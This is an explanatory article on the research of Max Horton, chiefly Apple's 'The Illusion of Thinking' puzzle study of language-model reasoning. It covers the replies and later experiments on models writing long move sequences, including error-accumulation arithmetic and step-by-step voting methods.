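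The team measured speed on a reconfigurable chip programmed to include the shift registers. Multiplying a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix took 34,331 clock cycles instead of 136,559, almost exactly the fourfold speedup expected from reading a quarter of the data. But the design used nearly six times as many of the chip's basic logic units, and the team timed only matrix multiplication, not a complete language model. An ordinary processor without such circuits would have to generate the numbers in software, which takes a relatively large amount of computation.

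SeedLM appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, according to Horton's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography. The page also lists two other 2025 papers. Horton is sixth of ten authors on *QuantSpec*, which speeds up language models by having a model draft tokens with little computation and then check them, and fourth of six on a paper about a system that detects who is speaking in a video. In January 2026 Horton still gave efficient machine learning on edge devices as the main focus. Horton's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, showed no paper later than October 2024 when checked in June 2026, but it also omits SeedLM, so it is poor evidence that the research had stopped.

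*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, late 2024), with Horton fifth of eight authors, had a different purpose: training language models to give answers that people prefer. Three of the others, Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and Mehrdad Farajtabar, later wrote "The Illusion of Thinking" with Horton. The usual training rewards good answers and penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy, because a model trained on reward alone can end up writing nonsense. SALSA instead uses as its reference the average of two models that started from the same weights and trained on the same data in a different random order. The midpoint between the two models performed well, as in Horton's earlier work on lines between networks, and its answers earned more reward than those of either model.

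GPT-4 Turbo judged SALSA's answers better than the standard method's in 50.7% to 57.2% of comparisons, depending on the model and test. All nine results favour SALSA, but several of the margins are too small to mean much individually. One of the tests has only 80 questions with two rounds each, so chance could easily move a result by 4 percentage points.

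## Co-authoring "The Illusion of Thinking", 2025 to 2026

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tests how well language models reason, which is outside Horton's usual subject. Apple's research site lists the first two of its six authors, Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh, as equal contributors. The paper has no breakdown of who did what, and Horton does not appear to have commented on it publicly, so Horton's role and how Horton came to join are undocumented.

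Horton may well have joined *The Illusion of Thinking* through colleagues. By the end of 2024, Horton had written OpenELM with Mirzadeh, CatLIP with Mehrdad Farajtabar, and SALSA with both of them and Keivan Alizadeh. Salehi, Farajtabar and Horton were also the first three authors listed on *CLIP meets Model Zoo Experts* (2023), which improves an image model by training it on labels from specialized vision models, much as Label Refinery did with classifiers.

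The other link is *GSM-Symbolic* by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). Everyone who wrote "The Illusion of Thinking" except Shojaee and Horton worked on it, and its acknowledgements, at least in the August 2025 version, thank "Max Horton" for feedback. The team took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, and made 50 new sets by changing the names and numbers in each question. A model that works out the answers should do about equally well on every set, but one model's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 percentage points. Most models also did better on the original questions than on the typical new set, perhaps because some originals had leaked into their training data, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

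The team then added irrelevant details to the questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

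### The puzzles

For the 2025 paper, the team chose four puzzles because they could raise the difficulty gradually and check every step of a solution.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven to the second peg, moves the largest to the third, and then moves the seven on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $N$ disks take $2^N-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

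In Checker Jumping, $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers swap sides in a row with one empty space, which takes $(N+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, whose reasoning they couldn't read. They collected 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked the list of moves in each answer and counted the whole answer as wrong if any move was illegal.

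Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did better than reasoning models given the same amount of computation. The reasoning models often found the right answer early and then carried on. In the Tower of Hanoi with two disks, for example, Claude wrote out the correct three-move solution and then went through it six more times. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model collapsed to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at around seven or eight disks.

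The number of moves does not explain all of this. Claude was nearly perfect at the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at the 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, usually making its first mistake by about the fourth move. The researchers suggest that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so such puzzles may have been rare in the models' training data.

Two further results surprised the researchers. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models first wrote longer chains of reasoning and then, near the point of collapse, shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Giving the models an algorithm for the puzzle didn't help. The researchers had expected it to, since following a procedure should take less work than inventing one.

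The algorithm test shows less than it appears to. Models have probably seen the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi many times, so a prompt that repeats it adds little. The team replied to this objection by running the same test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the algorithm they supplied for it is a trial-and-error search that tries each legal move in turn and goes back if the move leads nowhere, so a model given that algorithm still has to find the solution.

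### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, began as a joke. Alex Lawsen produced it with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which did most of the writing. Hongsup Shin, who runs a machine-learning journal club in Austin, first thought it was by Anthropic researchers. In a correction to a post also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shin (2025) explained that it was Lawsen's satire. Some of its points were still sound, and Apple's researchers changed their paper in two places that it had criticized.

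One was River Crossing, where the original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen pointed out that models had been marked wrong for failing to solve them. The revised paper leaves those sizes out and says only that the puzzle's structure changes at six pairs, where the boat needs room for four. This understates the mistake. But as the paper says, the mistake makes little difference to the result, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs.

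The other was the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a list for 12 disks takes around 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while one for 13 disks takes around 82,000 and does not. The revised paper stops at 12 disks. The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list needs fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen's first version had estimated that models would reach the limit at far fewer disks, because it assumed that they rewrite the whole list at every step of their reasoning. The revised version withdraws that assumption.

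Lawsen argued instead that the models choose to stop early. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model stopped partway through its list of moves and wrote that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move comes long before the end, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. This is a good reply, because a model that merely cuts its answer short should get the moves right until it stops, though a model that has stopped working carefully might also make early mistakes.

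Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable figures. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, likewise accepted in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that performance drops sharply, but they blamed the experimental set-up and called the problem an "agentic gap".

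Apple's researchers respond that programs for these puzzles are common in training data, so a model can reproduce one without solving the puzzle. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. This is a fair reason to forbid tools in a test of step-by-step work, but it also means the test measures whether a model can carry out a long procedure without error, which is only one part of reasoning. A mathematician who understands the Tower of Hanoi might still make a mistake when writing out 255 moves from memory.

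### How small errors add up

A sharp collapse doesn't require a sharp loss of ability. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and that errors are independent. The chance of a perfect solution for $N$ disks is then

$$P = p^{\,2^N-1}$$

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
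| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 1.7% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves most five-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk ones. Early mistakes are good evidence against the output-limit explanation, but they are consistent with this one. If the first error comes around move 40 on average, the model gets about 97.5% of moves right, which gives it about a 0.2% chance of solving an eight-disk puzzle.

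Shojaee and colleagues tried to answer the objection with a test at temperature zero. A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, and the temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks in this test, whereas with normal sampling it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. The researchers concluded that sampling long sequences is not the main cause of the collapse.

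This rules out errors from random sampling, but errors can still accumulate. The most probable token can be wrong, and the model will then fail in the same place every time. One wrong move still makes the whole list incorrect.

The short puzzles are a better answer to the argument from accumulated error. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve an 11-move River Crossing about 90% of the time. To fail in, say, 24 attempts out of 25, it would have to get only about 75% of moves right. Something besides its length must make River Crossing hard for these models. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the reasoning gets shorter near the collapse, or why Claude made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12. Accumulated error therefore probably explains much of the Tower of Hanoi result, but much less of the other results.

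### One move at a time

Researchers later tested this by splitting the puzzles up. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Cognizant AI Lab, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model.

For each move, they called the model afresh and gave it a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replied with one move and the new position. They threw away replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because confused answers tended to be long. They then repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of $k$ votes picks the right move with probability

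$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p$ at 99.9% and a lead of three, the chance of an error is about one in a billion per move, and the chance of getting through all million moves is about 99.9%. With $p$ at 99%, the chance of getting through them all is about one in three. This works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong both times.

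They also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, which supports the view that larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles are longer rather than harder. This finding doesn't overturn Apple's result, because their program kept track of the puzzle and corrected errors, while the models Apple tested had to do everything in one answer.

Checker Jumping proved harder. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), of the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, tested newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, without tools. They gave the models a strategy for identifying a good move at each position, which removed the search that Apple's earlier prompt had required. Asking for one move at a time generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once, but the models got some moves wrong more than half the time. Voting didn't help with those moves because the wrong answer received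 the most votes.

The models mostly chose the right move and then wrote down the new board incorrectly, for instance by leaving out one checker in a long row of the same colour. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, would help. If they are right, part of the difficulty comes from how the puzzle is written down.

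In their own remedy, the model predicts eight moves ahead whenever its answers for a single move disagree. They combine predictions from the current position and the one before it, because the model may get a move wrong from one position but right from the other. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini succeeded in 56% of runs, compared with 16% for voting on single moves. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, while Apple's team had reported collapse at four, or 24 moves. Each solution took about 43 million tokens. Newer models can get much further than those of early 2025, but in these tests they still needed a lot of outside help to carry out long procedures reliably.

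### "Fundamental barriers"

Shojaee and colleagues concluded from their puzzles that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They acknowledged that the puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning tasks, but the broader claim attracted most of the attention.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, thought the paper's conclusions were "being vastly overstated", Tech Brew reported in *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models*. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the paper looked like a more thorough version of the trick questions people already used to expose language models' failings. But Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of these models, said the paper and costly failed attempts to build a GPT-5-level system were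 together very bad news for the field.

Later results have undercut the broader claim. Reasoning models soon won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contrast that Quanta Magazine drew in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026). During 2026, AI systems also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Recalling a familiar solution cannot produce a new proof of that kind, so whatever barrier the puzzles revealed did not stop these systems from reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

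New proofs don't contradict the narrower claim that the models of early 2025 couldn't write out long lists of moves correctly in one go without tools. A system can be very good at finding proofs and still be unreliable at that task, because it can make false starts and check and repair each step while looking for a proof, whereas Apple's simulator rejected a list at its first wrong move.

Horton's co-authors Mirzadeh and Farajtabar continued to defend the general view in *Beyond Benchmarks*, an Apple talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025. They described true reasoning as solving novel problems, breaking them into steps and eventually generating new hypotheses, and said that current systems largely lacked these abilities. Horton was not a speaker.

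The paper does not discuss existential risk. Someone who accepts the broader claim that language models can't reason might worry less about them becoming dangerous. Horton appears to have made no public statement on whether language models reason or on the risks of advanced AI, so neither that claim nor Marcus's conclusion should be attributed to him.
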